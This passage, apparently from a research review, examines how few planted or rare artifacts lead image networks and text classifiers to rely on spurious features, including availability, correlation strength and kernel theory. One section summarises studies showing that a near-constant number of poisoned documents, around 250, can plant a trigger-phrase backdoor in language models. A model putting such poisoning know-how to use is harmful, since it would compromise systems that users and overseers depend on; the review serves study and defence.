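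On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they planted a pattern in 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 100, 2,000 or 5,000 images. On CIFAR-10, they used the same counts up to 100, then 500 and 1,000. They tested two target classes in each dataset and trained five networks from different random starting points in each setting. For the greyscale MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, they used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. For CIFAR-10, they used ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters.

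The spurious score from the first section is the share of test images for which the target class gains more than 0.1 in probability. With the strongest noise pattern, it rose significantly between zero and three planted images in all six combinations of dataset and class, and in some cases a single image out of 60,000 was enough. The network also learned to associate the pattern resembling a one with "zero" when they planted it on zeros.

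The paper's percentages do not match its counts. It lists 10 to 100 images as 0.001% to 0.01% of the training data, but the correct shares, shown in the table, are 17 to 20 times higher.

| Planted images | Share of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST | Share of CIFAR-10 | Share of one CIFAR-10 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0017% | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 0.005% | 0.006% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 0.017% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
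| 100 | 0.17% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1,000 | not tested | 2% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 8.3% | not tested | not tested |

The counts of planted images in the MNIST experiment are close together at the low end and far apart above 100. If a network starts to rely on a pattern somewhere between 100 and 2,000 images, the experiment cannot show where. Training ran for 70 passes through the data, so three planted images gave a network 210 chances to learn the pattern.

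### What the pattern does to a clean network

The strongest noise pattern adds half of full brightness to the average pixel, which hides much of the picture. A network trained without the pattern still has to divide its probability among the ten classes, and it may favour the target class by chance. Its spurious score is then high although it has learned nothing about the pattern. If it favours another class, its score starts near zero, and training on planted images has to overcome that tendency before the score rises.

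Yang and colleagues measured this baseline on five clean networks per setting, which may be too few if clean networks differ a lot. Suppose the five score 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Their average is 0.24, but one more run could easily move it by 0.1, and a planted network's score of 0.5 would be hard to interpret.

*Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022) uses a different control, a random feature. The researchers planted a feature in exactly one training image, then compared the network's confidence in that image's label when a picture carried the planted feature and when it carried a random one. They did this for 100 randomly chosen images per dataset. On average, the planted feature raised confidence significantly. For some images it did not, and the researchers suggest that chance differences between training runs may explain why.

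Hartley and Tsaftaris, in *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (2022), also found that one image can be enough for a network to memorise a feature. They used the same three datasets as Yang and colleagues and saw the effect before the networks had begun to overfit on average. The effect was slightly stronger when the image was hard to learn, as the linear model predicts, but the correlation was weak. According to the theory in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (2023), memorisation also depends on how closely the model's representation of the artifact alone matches its representation of the complete training image.

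### Shifted probabilities and wrong answers

Yang and colleagues also added each pattern to all test images outside the target class and measured accuracy. Accuracy began to fall below that of clean networks at around 10 to 100 planted images. A learning threshold based on wrong answers is therefore at least roughly ten times as high as one based on shifted probabilities.

Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. Across all patterns and counts, it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST. Evaluating such a network on clean test data therefore gives no reason to suspect it.

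In some settings, accuracy on patterned images did not fall even with fairly large numbers of planted images, but the planted images still affected the network in another way. Yang and colleagues trained an attack model to guess from a network's output whether an image had been in its training set. When there were few planted images, the guesses were generally more accurate for them than for other images. The networks in this test were trained on only a quarter of each dataset, so ten planted images made up 0.07% of the MNIST training data instead of 0.017%. The test is also indirect, because a network that memorised the entire image would give the same result as one that had learned the pattern.

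### Small marks and different networks

The figure of one to three images applies to noise over the whole picture, and small marks needed more images. In a comparison of network types, only the MLPs learned the strongest small mark from fewer than 100 images. A convolutional network on the same grey pictures needed slightly more, and the spurious scores of the CIFAR-10 networks stayed very low for this mark.

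Yang and colleagues conclude that patterns spread over many pixels may be easier to learn than concentrated ones. However, their noise patterns were also larger, where they measured size as the distance between a picture with the pattern and the same picture without it. On CIFAR-10, the strongest small mark had a size of 4.3, while the noise patterns ranged from 7.7 for the weakest to 23.2 for the strongest. Across the seven patterns, size correlated closely with the average spurious score (0.84 to 0.98, depending on the dataset). The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of spread from that of size.

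It is also unclear how much of the difference between networks comes from their architecture. The MLPs trained on grey pictures in a fixed position, while the CIFAR-10 training procedure randomly shifted each picture by up to four pixels and mirrored half of them. A shift can push a mark in the top left corner partly or completely out of the picture, and mirroring moves it to the other side. The CIFAR-10 networks were therefore shown the small mark less often and less consistently than the number of planted examples suggests. Shifts have little effect on a pattern that covers the whole picture, which may be why ResNet-20 learned the noise so easily.

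A network's number of parameters (adjustable weights) did not predict how much it relied on the patterns. Three MLPs of different sizes had similar scores, and so did ResNets with 20 to 110 layers. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, relied on the patterns slightly less than ResNet-20 despite having about 500 times as many parameters.

Yang and colleagues suspected that a network whose answers depend on few pixels would also learn a small mark more readily. They tested this by deleting random pixels from test images. The MLPs were the least sensitive to the deletions, still giving the right class a probability of about 0.9 on MNIST with half of the non-zero pixels gone. Since the MLPs were also the quickest to learn the small mark, the result contradicts the hypothesis, although Yang and colleagues present it as support.

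### Regularisation and removal

Weight decay and input noise reduced reliance without removing it. Yang and colleagues report these results as averages over 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 100 planted images, so one cannot tell how far either method moves the learning threshold. They also tried gradient clipping, which limits how much a single training step can change the weights, but it could not reduce the spurious score without also reducing accuracy. Training with Adam produced slightly more reliance than training with plain stochastic gradient descent.

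In Hartley and Tsaftaris's experiments, by contrast, regularisation made memorisation of a single feature more likely. The two papers use different measures, which may explain some of the disagreement. Weight decay can also make memorisation more or less likely in the linear model.

Yang and colleagues took networks that had learned the strongest noise pattern from 3 to 100 planted images and trained them for another 70 passes on the data without those images. The spurious scores stayed about the same. A second method, which estimates what the network would have been without the planted images, also failed. An organisation that discovers a few bad images in its training data may therefore have to retrain the network from scratch.

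### Ten photographs with a natural background

Natural artifacts can be just as rare. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier face-recognition training set with one picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The network trained on it gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to other people on pink backgrounds.

To test natural artifacts more systematically, they used NICO++, a collection of photographs in sixty classes and six contexts, such as autumn, grass and dim light. For each trial they chose one context and removed every training image that had it, except for a small number from a single class, such as airplanes in autumn. They then trained a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on ImageNet. After training, they counted how many test images of other classes in that context the network assigned to the chosen class, and compared this count with the count for networks trained on no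 images in that context.

Ten images had a statistically significant effect in five of nine trials. The NICO++ training set has about 39,000 images, so ten are roughly 0.026% of it, slightly more than the "less than 0.02%" given in the paper. The classes are small, so ten images are between 1.5% and 2% of an average class.

Chance alone would produce a significant result in about one trial in twenty, which is fewer than one of these nine, so the five positive trials are good evidence that ten natural images can be enough. The other four show that ten are not always enough. In one of them, with bicycles on grass, the effect became significant at 20 images. In every trial with grass or dim light it was significant at 100, so at least in those contexts the null results mean that the network needed more images, not that it was immune. The test could also have missed a weak effect at ten images,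 because each setting had only five training runs.

These thresholds probably vary more than those for noise because the network has to learn what different images have in common. Ten copies of the same noise are identical, while ten dim photographs differ in brightness, colour and subject. The network's earlier training on ImageNet may also have helped with some contexts more than others. The researchers had removed the context from all other classes, so no training image contradicted the association, as some would in an ordinary photo collection, where bears and bicycles also appear in autumn.

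### Does the count or the fraction matter?

Yang and colleagues kept each dataset at a fixed size, so the number of planted images and their fraction of the dataset always rose together. Their results therefore can't show which of the two determines the effect. Three planted images might have the same effect in a dataset of 60 million as in one of 60,000, or it might take 3,000 in the larger dataset. To separate count from fraction, an experiment has to vary the number of clean images while keeping the number of planted ones the same.

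In the linear model from the previous section, an artifact's effect depends on the fraction of the dataset that contains it, and reaches half its full size at a fraction q. This q is proportional to how much clean images naturally vary along the artifact's direction. If they hardly vary in that direction, q is close to zero, and adding clean images makes little difference because they provide no evidence against the artifact. Learning then depends on whether training has visited the planted examples often enough, which depends on their count. The failed removal experiment is consistent with this, since seventy more passes through clean images did not weaken the association, although the outcome may also depend on the learning rate during those passes.

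### Poisoned documents in language models

The most thorough test of whether the number of planted examples or their fraction of the training data matters comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported the largest experiment of its kind up to then, run by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They planted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. This is a backdoor, the text equivalent of an artifact with a changed label.

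They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each received about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given computing budget. Larger models received more clean text, so the planted documents made up a smaller share of their training data. They also trained separate models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount of text. With 100, 250 or 500 planted documents and three runs per setting, they trained 72 models in total.

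Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable, and counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but they saw no successful attack with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the outcome stayed much the same even though the fraction differed by a factor of about 22. They tested no counts between 100 and 250, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range.

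In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share. But when many poisoned examples arrived in the same training step, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive steps that include poisoned data, but leave this for future work.

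The pattern also held for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The added clean examples were harmless instructions that did not contradict the backdoor. The experiments did not include data in which the trigger often appears and the model should ignore it.

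In the main experiment, model size and dataset size rose together. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could cancel out dilution by the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the data are evidence against strong dilution, but they cover only a fourfold range of dataset sizes and only the two smaller models. Souly and colleagues think both effects may be present. In its announcement, Anthropic limits the claim to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than many commercial systems. Continued training on clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

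### Follow-up experiments in 2026

The clearest replication is *SilentCall* (2026), which reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as learned if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even though 750 examples made up almost half of the data in one combination. Runs with about 1,000 or more poisoned examples often succeeded. Success had no consistent relation to the poisoned share of the data. However, the runs covered only a narrow range of clean data, and results near the threshold depended on the random starting point.

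That threshold is at least three times the 250 documents reported by Souly and colleagues, and it comes from a model that had already finished its main training. The behaviour was more complicated than producing gibberish, and the success criterion was strict. The number of planted examples needed may vary widely between behaviours even if it barely depends on the amount of clean data.

The number of examples needed also varies with the model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines small sets of extra weights trained on top of an existing language model. A model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion, though the larger model had only one to four runs at each count. Close to the threshold, the result also depended on which examples the attacker chose. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues,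 2026) used the same training corpus for three model sizes. Backdoors could survive later clean training, and survived more often in the larger models.

Size does not always have this effect. *ToxScreen* (2026) compares several attack goals in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and finds no regular pattern. Backdoors that cause misclassification worked almost every time in the models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, but only 2% to 15% of the time in one model with 8 billion. Backdoors that change the sentiment of an answer worked at four sizes and failed completely at two others, including the largest. We therefore can't assume that 250, or any other number of planted examples, applies to all language models.

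### From language models back to images

The language-model results on whether the count or the fraction of planted examples matters apply to one kind of artifact, a trigger that almost never appears in clean data and is paired with a changed output. A planted noise pattern or an unusual coloured square also almost never appears in clean data, so adding clean images would probably dilute its effect only a little, but this is an inference from text to images.

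The counts for image networks do not apply to language models. A language model usually reads each document once during its main training, while the image networks of Yang and colleagues saw each planted picture 70 times. Three pictures shown 70 times make 210 presentations, close to the 250 from 250 documents shown once. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since a network learns less from a repetition than from a new example, but it shows that a count means little without the number of passes through the data. The studies also measure success differently, and a small shift in probability is much easier to produce than a page of gibberish.

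Image studies with changed labels tend to report the poisoning rate but not the number of poisoned images. Yang and colleagues note that backdoor papers often use a single fixed rate, such as 0.1%, which is 50 images in CIFAR-10. *CIS-BA* (2025) varies the rate for a backdoor in object detection, where a network has to locate objects as well as name them. The attack's success rose with the poisoned share and levelled off above 0.9%. That rate would be 450 images in a dataset of 50,000 and 9,000 in a dataset of a million. If success depends on the count, the 0.9% figure applies only to datasets about the size of the one in the experiment.

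The lowest counts here come from correctly labelled images, even though one might expect changed labels to need fewer examples. This may be because the strongest noise pattern is much larger than a typical backdoor patch, and because Yang and colleagues looked for a small change in probability, while backdoor researchers usually count changed answers. A fair comparison would plant the same pattern in the same images twice, once with correct labels and once with changed labels, and apply the same test to both.

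### Rare artifacts that sometimes mislead

In all the image counts above, the artifact appeared in only one class. Real artifacts are often less closely tied to a single class. For example, a watermark may appear on 15 pictures of horses and five pictures of something else.

The regression from the previous section gives a rough idea of the effect. If the core features predict equally well with and without the artifact, a fixed number of rare artifact images shifts the prediction by (p − b)/(1 − b) times the shift at perfect correlation, where p is the artifact's correlation strength and b is the target class's share of the dataset. With ten equal classes, a correlation strength of 50% leaves 44% of the shift, and 20% leaves 11%. This extends the earlier illustration and is not a published result. A deep network could memorise the few exceptions and keep relying on the artifact elsewhere.

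Very rare artifacts can be perfectly correlated with a class by accident. A mark that occurs on a single image always predicts that image's class. If a mark occurs on three random images in a dataset with ten equal classes, the chance that all three belong to the same class is 1%. A large dataset may contain thousands of incidental marks, such as a scratch on a lens or a date stamp, and of every thousand that occur on three images each, about ten will occur in only one class. For a mark on ten images the chance is one in a billion, so a perfect correlation nearly always has a systematic cause, such as a photographer who contributed pictures of only one class. The experiments with one to three planted images therefore describe something that happens by chance in ordinary data, whereas those with 100 or more describe a special case of a much wider range of artifacts.

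## How correlation strength, salience and availability change what is learned

Suppose every picture in a training set contains a coloured circle and a coloured square, and the colour of each one predicts the right label 90% of the time. Both features then have an injection rate of 100% and the same correlation strength. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) trained ResNet-18 on pictures of this kind, keeping the square the same size and making the circle up to five times as large. The larger the circle, the more the network relied on it instead of the square. Injection rate and correlation strength cannot explain this result, but the shapes also differ in availability, which is how easily the network extracts each one.

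### Separating predictivity from availability

Hermann and colleagues use the word *predictivity* for the share of examples in which a feature points to the right label. With two equally frequent classes, this is the same as correlation strength, and 50% means that the feature carries no information. They generate data in two steps so that they can set predictivity and availability separately:

- They draw two numbers for each example, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +μ in one class and −μ in the other. The feature points to the right label when the number has the right sign, so μ = 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90% and μ = 1.64 gives 95%.
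- They turn the two numbers into an input with 100 dimensions. Each number stretches along its own random direction by a factor α, and the input is the sum of the two. A larger α makes a feature more available and leaves its predictivity unchanged.

They can also pass a feature through several layers of a random network before adding it to the input, which makes it harder to recover. They call this nesting.

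After training, they test the network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features, including many in which the features disagree. Their reliance score amounts to

reliance = |2A_s − 1| − |2A_c − 1|,

where A_s is the share of grid points at which the network's answer agrees with the shortcut, and A_c the share at which it agrees with the core feature. A network that uses only the shortcut scores +1, and one that uses only the core feature scores −1. The score compares two features, so it differs from reliance as defined earlier, which is the effect of adding or removing an artifact.

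The *shortcut bias* is the network's score minus the score of a statistically optimal classifier. The subtraction is necessary because an optimal classifier also makes some use of a less predictive feature. In most of the experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 90%, and the two numbers had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 85%, the optimal classifier's score is about −0.67. A network with a bias of 0.5 would then use the shortcut far too much but still rely more on the core feature. Any positive bias means the shortcut has the larger influence only when the two features are equally predictive.

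Hermann and colleagues trained on 3,200 examples and averaged over ten runs. Their standard network had eight layers of 128 units and used ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, networks could favour a shortcut that was less predictive than the core feature. Their illustrated example has a bias of 0.53.

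Linear networks showed little bias towards the shortcut, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear function was enough to produce a bias. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature and had a predictivity of 85%, the bias grew with the number of layers. Nesting a feature more deeply had a similar effect to weakening it. When both features were equally strong but the core feature was more deeply nested, the networks were biased towards the shortcut.

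In the picture experiment, the circle's colour was the shortcut and the square's colour was the core feature. When the circle was four times as large as the square, ResNet-18 was biased towards the circle even if the circle was less predictive. Size, an aspect of salience here, made the feature more available, whereas nesting makes a feature less available without making it smaller.

### Shortcuts as leading patterns of a kernel

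The *neural tangent kernel* helps to explain these results. It is a table showing, for every pair of training images, how much a small training step on one image changes the network's output for the other. In very wide networks the table stays almost constant during training, so researchers can calculate in advance what the network learns and how fast.

The calculation splits the network's outputs over all images into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which determines how fast the network learns it. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, the network will have learned only 37% of the second pattern by the time it has learned 99% of the first.

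Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, apply this to linear networks and data that form clusters, such as birds photographed over water and birds photographed over land. Take a cluster that holds a share π of the data and whose centre lies at a distance m from the origin, and let v be the average noise variance. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, then

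- the eigenvalue is v + πm², so the network learns large clusters faster, and
- after training, the cluster's centre contributes πm²/(v + πm²) to the output.

With k = πm²/v, the contribution is k/(k + 1), the same curve as for a rare artifact in the linear regression described earlier. A shortcut shared by most of the data is therefore learned earlier and has a larger final influence. If the noise v is close to zero, however, every cluster contributes almost fully, regardless of its size. Lim and colleagues confirmed this with a small ReLU network on points in a plane, where the class boundary moved with cluster size only when the points were widely scattered.

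To apply the idea to real networks, they measured availability, which is how closely a labelling of the images lines up with the kernel's fastest patterns. On MNIST digits with a patch in the corner, the patch's availability rose as they enlarged it from one pixel to seven by seven. In several image collections, availability was also higher for the shortcut labels than for the true labels. With a squared-error loss, it was higher by 0.083 on digits with a misleading colour and by 0.018 on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land and water backgrounds.

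The Waterbirds result is partly circular. Lim and colleagues constructed the shortcut label from a trained network's predictions on test images. The label separates "waterbird on water" from everything else, so it mixes bird and background. A match between the network's own predictions and its fastest patterns is less surprising than a match between the background alone and those patterns would be.

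### Are availability and correlation strength independent causes?

Lim and colleagues also varied the correlation between the shortcut and the true label. The measured availability of the shortcut rose with the correlation, and they conclude that a stronger correlation makes a shortcut easier to learn. A simple calculation shows that measured availability would rise even if the artifact were no easier to extract.

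Suppose each image has an artifact of strength p that takes one of two values, such as red or blue, and a core feature of strength c. There is no noise and the two classes are equally frequent. Let r be twice the artifact's predictivity minus one, so r is 0 at 50% and 0.9 at 95%. For a linear network, the availability measure is then

(p² + r²c²) / √(p⁴ + c⁴ + 2r²p²c²).

| Strength of the artifact | Predictivity 50% | Predictivity 80% | Predictivity 95% |
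|---|---|---|---|
| Half that of the core feature | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Equal to the core feature | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Twice that of the core feature | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The artifact looks the same in every column, but its measured availability rises because red images increasingly belong to one class, so the core feature also helps to separate red from blue. Availability is measured for a labelling of a particular dataset, and the artifact's value includes some of the core feature's availability. A researcher who treats availability and correlation strength as separate causes would count part of the correlation twice.

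Hermann and colleagues set the factor α in their experiments without reference to the labels, so it doesn't have this problem. For natural artifacts, one could reasonably measure availability on images in which the artifact is unrelated to the class instead. Even then, the effects of availability and predictivity would not simply add up. A feature with a predictivity of 50% doesn't help predict the class, however available it is, and the network may learn a feature with 95% predictivity too late if its availability is low.

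Lim and colleagues report a case where their measure of availability fails. They shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a network from scratch. Its answers on test images matched the background more closely than the bird, but the background had a lower availability than the true label. The network had first learned to call everything a landbird, the more frequent class, and that answer agreed better with the true label than with the background.

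### A 90% patch against a 95% shape

A network can learn to rely on the less predictive of two features, even when the other would give higher accuracy. For example, a patch might point to the right class in 90% of training images and the object's shape in 95%, with errors that are independent within each class. The two disagree in 14% of images, made up of 9.5% where the shape is right and 4.5% where the patch is right. A classifier should therefore follow the shape whenever they conflict, which gives 95% accuracy, compared with 90% for following the patch.

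If the patch is twice as strong as the shape in the input, and a linear model is trained in small steps from zero, each feature's effect on the output initially grows at a rate of strength² × (2 × predictivity − 1). This is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 for the patch and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for the shape. The table shows how the effects change during training, with time in arbitrary units.

| Training time | Effect of the patch | Effect of the shape | Answer when they conflict |
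|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.08 | follows the patch |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.28 | follows the patch |
| 2.3 | 0.48 | 0.47 | nearly tied |
| Complete | 0.32 | 0.67 | follows the shape |

The model relies on the patch at first because it learns the patch faster. While the patch accounts for most of the labels, little error remains to strengthen the model's reliance on the shape. The shape overtakes the patch only after about three times as long as the patch takes to peak, so a model that stops training early keeps following the patch. With complete training, the strengths of the two features no longer matter to a linear model, which is consistent with the small bias that Hermann and colleagues measured in linear networks.

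For ReLU networks, the kernel analysis predicts a lasting bias toward the feature with the larger product of strength and μ. Since μ is 1.28 for the patch and 1.64 for the shape, the network should be more sensitive to the patch when the patch is more than 1.28 times as strong (1.64/1.28), and a patch twice as strong is well above that threshold.

This part of the theory predicts the direction of the effect but little about its size. It assumes a very wide network with one hidden layer and very little scatter within each class, an assumption that Lim and colleagues criticise as unrealistic. It also replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation. In the resulting formulas, the two features differ only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the theory can't be used to predict how many conflicting images the network would get wrong.

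### Strength scores for text features

An informal 2026 study of text classifiers tested whether each feature has a fixed strength that determines which of two competing features a classifier follows. In the training texts, both features predicted the class perfectly, so correlation strength could not favor either one. For example, one class contained computer code with Spanish text and the other contained English prose. The study then tested the classifiers on the missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code, to see which feature they followed.

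The study covered 37 features, including language, capital letters, planted words, flattery and lying. These formed 663 usable pairs, each of which can be correlated in two ways (for example, Spanish with code or Spanish with prose), giving 1,326 contests. For every contest, the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model as a classifier. They also fitted *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on the unchanged model's internal activity.

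They then gave each feature a single score, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts how strongly the classifier follows one feature over the other. To test the scores, they left out one pair at a time, computed the scores from the rest and predicted which feature in the left-out pair the classifier would follow. The prediction was right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. Language and a spelling that replaces letters with digits were among the strongest features, and lying and flattery were among the weakest.

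Giving each feature a single score is an approximation, because in a few pairs the winner changed when the researchers reversed the correlation. The scores also depended on the training method as well as the feature. The rankings for fine-tuning and for probes agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.63). When two features had almost equal scores, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs used neither and gave the same answer to nearly every text.

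The study also varied salience by making the losing feature more intense, for instance by turning every sentence of a mildly false text into an absurd lie. On average, this multiplied the odds in that feature's favour by about 40 in fine-tuned classifiers (an increase of 3.7 in log-odds) and by about 1.25 in probes (0.22). Clear contests usually had much larger margins, so the added intensity rarely changed the winner. It reversed 58% of the near-ties under fine-tuning, but only one of the 663 probe contests.

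The write-up reports that an AI system carried out most of the experiments and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. Its author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being correct. The largest worry is the training texts, which language models wrote and labelled and the author only spot-checked. The general finding that some features reliably beat others agrees with the image experiments, so it deserves more trust than the individual scores.

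### Correlation below 100%

Training data penalises a network for following an artifact only when some examples break the artifact's correlation with the label. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) reports a sweep on CIFAR-10 that varied only the correlation between a shortcut and the label.

| Correlation of the shortcut | Accuracy on clean images | Reported reliance on the shortcut |
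|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.2% | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 74.8% | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 58.5% | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 10.2% | 1.0 |

Clean accuracy falls slowly between 0.5 and 0.8, faster up to 0.95, and then drops to chance level for ten classes. Reported reliance rises between 0.5 and 0.8 but is the same at 0.95 as at 0.8, even though clean accuracy is 16 points lower, so the two columns evidently measure different things. Only the result at 0.95 has a reported spread, which is 2.3 points over four runs.

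Reliance is already 0.4 at the lowest correlation tested, 0.5, so the sweep cannot show where it begins. If the correlation is the share of images whose shortcut matches the label, 0.5 is far above the 0.1 expected by chance in a task with ten classes. Finding the learning threshold would require testing several settings between 0.1 and 0.5.

The collapse at the upper end is easier to interpret. Under the same reading, a correlation of 0.95 leaves 2,500 exceptions in a training set of 50,000 images, and a correlation of 1.0 leaves none. The text study found that the number of exceptions mattered more than their fraction, in both fine-tuned classifiers and probes. If that is also true of images, a correlation of 0.95 in a dataset of 1,000 images, which leaves only 50 exceptions, could be almost as harmful as a perfect correlation.

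Weight decay also affects what networks learn. At a correlation of 0.95, the CIFAR-10 networks kept relying on the shortcut when weight decay was weak and learned little of anything when it was strong. Clean accuracy peaked at about 58% with intermediate weight decay.

Hermann and colleagues ran a similar sweep on Waterbirds, with the bird's predictivity fixed at 99%. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on birds against their usual background and fell on birds against the opposite one. The accuracy of a statistically optimal classifier would have changed far less. They found the same pattern in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, when they trained a network to predict the label "attractive" and varied how often that label coincided with a smile.

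Lim and colleagues report results on Waterbirds at a correlation of 95%, using a network pretrained on ImageNet. The network recognised 93% of waterbirds on water but only 47% of those on land. It misclassified 24% of landbirds on water as waterbirds, against 0.6% of landbirds on land. The background thus changed the answer for about 45% of waterbirds and 23% of landbirds.

In the test with dogs and cats, most of the training cats were dark. The network classified both light and dark dogs correctly 94% of the time, but it mistook 77% of light cats for dogs, compared with only 9% of dark cats. Someone who tested only dogs would have concluded that the network did not rely on fur colour.

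### The difficulty of the core feature

The learning threshold also depends on how hard the core features are to learn. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that simpler artifacts and stronger correlations both slow the learning of the core feature. Even an artifact about as complex as the core feature slowed it. The paper also finds that the artifact gives a stronger training signal than the core feature only above a certain correlation.

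The speeds in the worked example suggest where such a threshold could lie. If the shape is 95% predictive, the model at first learns a patch faster than the shape when the patch is twice as strong and more than 61% predictive. A patch of equal strength must be more than 95% predictive, and a patch half as strong is never learned faster at first. These values show which feature leads early in training. The model starts to use the patch at any predictivity above 50%, so a test with a low cut-off would find reliance on the patch at predictivities well below these values.

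The exclusive-or (XOR) is an extreme case of a difficult core feature, because the label depends on whether two inputs differ and neither input alone carries any information. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) pairs this task with an artifact that a linear model could use. The paper proves that the artifact inevitably dominates in a two-layer ReLU network if its correlation is as strong as possible. It also describes several abrupt transitions during training, so change is not always gradual.

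Few image experiments both vary the correlation and measure reliance. *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (2022) added a white corner patch to MNIST images and varied how reliable the patch was across datasets. However, the paper tracks a statistic of the network's internal activity during training, which does not give a learning threshold.

### The network and its training

How available an artifact is depends on the network as well as the artifact. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, put a white 4×4-pixel patch on images from four datasets, in a different position for each class, so that its position predicted the class perfectly. They compared accuracy on test images with and without the patch. Vision transformers, which compare all regions of an image with each other, lost the most accuracy without it, followed by multilayer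 perceptrons and then convolutional networks. Convolutional filters respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears, which may have made a patch that differed only in position less available to convolutional networks. A patch that differed in colour could produce a different ranking.

Earlier training also affects which features a network relies on. Lim and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained from scratch classified dogs and cats largely by the misleading colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the animal. ImageNet contains many dogs and cats, so pretraining had made the core feature more available.

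The training procedure has less consistent effects. Suhail and Sethi report more reliance at high learning rates. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias on coloured MNIST digits, and attributed this to the greater randomness of the training steps. A higher learning rate usually adds randomness too, so the two results are hard to combine into a single rule.

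Li and colleagues also found that random noise in the inputs increased the bias, but Yang and colleagues used input noise to reduce reliance on rare patterns. Both results fit the linear model, in which noise reduces reliance on rare artifacts but can increase reliance on frequent ones, such as the digits' colours.

### From synthetic features to natural ones

An experimenter can double the strength of a synthetic feature without changing anything else, but can rarely do this with a natural one. A water background, for example, differs from a land background in colour, texture and brightness, and nobody knows its strength α.

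Hermann and colleagues came closest to such an experiment with Waterbirds. They edited the images by enlarging the birds or by removing parts of the background, turning it grey, blurring it or covering it with noise. They did at least 500 training runs for each kind of edit. Accuracy on birds in front of the opposite background improved as the background became less available. The effect also appeared when they trained only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet. These results therefore extend the effect beyond circles, squares and random vectors.

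The edits are less controlled than a change in α. Enlarging a bird shrinks the background but also shows the bird in more detail, so part of the improvement may come from making the core feature more available. Removing half of a background may lower its predictivity as well as its availability.

Synthetic experiments can therefore show that availability affects reliance when predictivity is fixed, and in which direction, but they cannot give a learning threshold for a hospital marker or a tissue stain. That threshold depends on how available the artifact is to the particular network and how hard the disease is to recognise. It is more practical to plant artifacts of several strengths in the hospital's own images, using the same network and training procedure, and measure reliance on each. This gives a range of thresholds for the real core feature, though where the natural artifact falls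 in that range is still an estimate.

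## Whether explanations and human reviewers reveal a planted artifact

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether tools isolate an artifact that a network has learned and whether people recognise it. They applied three kinds of explanation to networks that demonstrably relied on a planted artifact, then asked 200 people whether they would recommend such networks for use.

### An artifact on every image of one class

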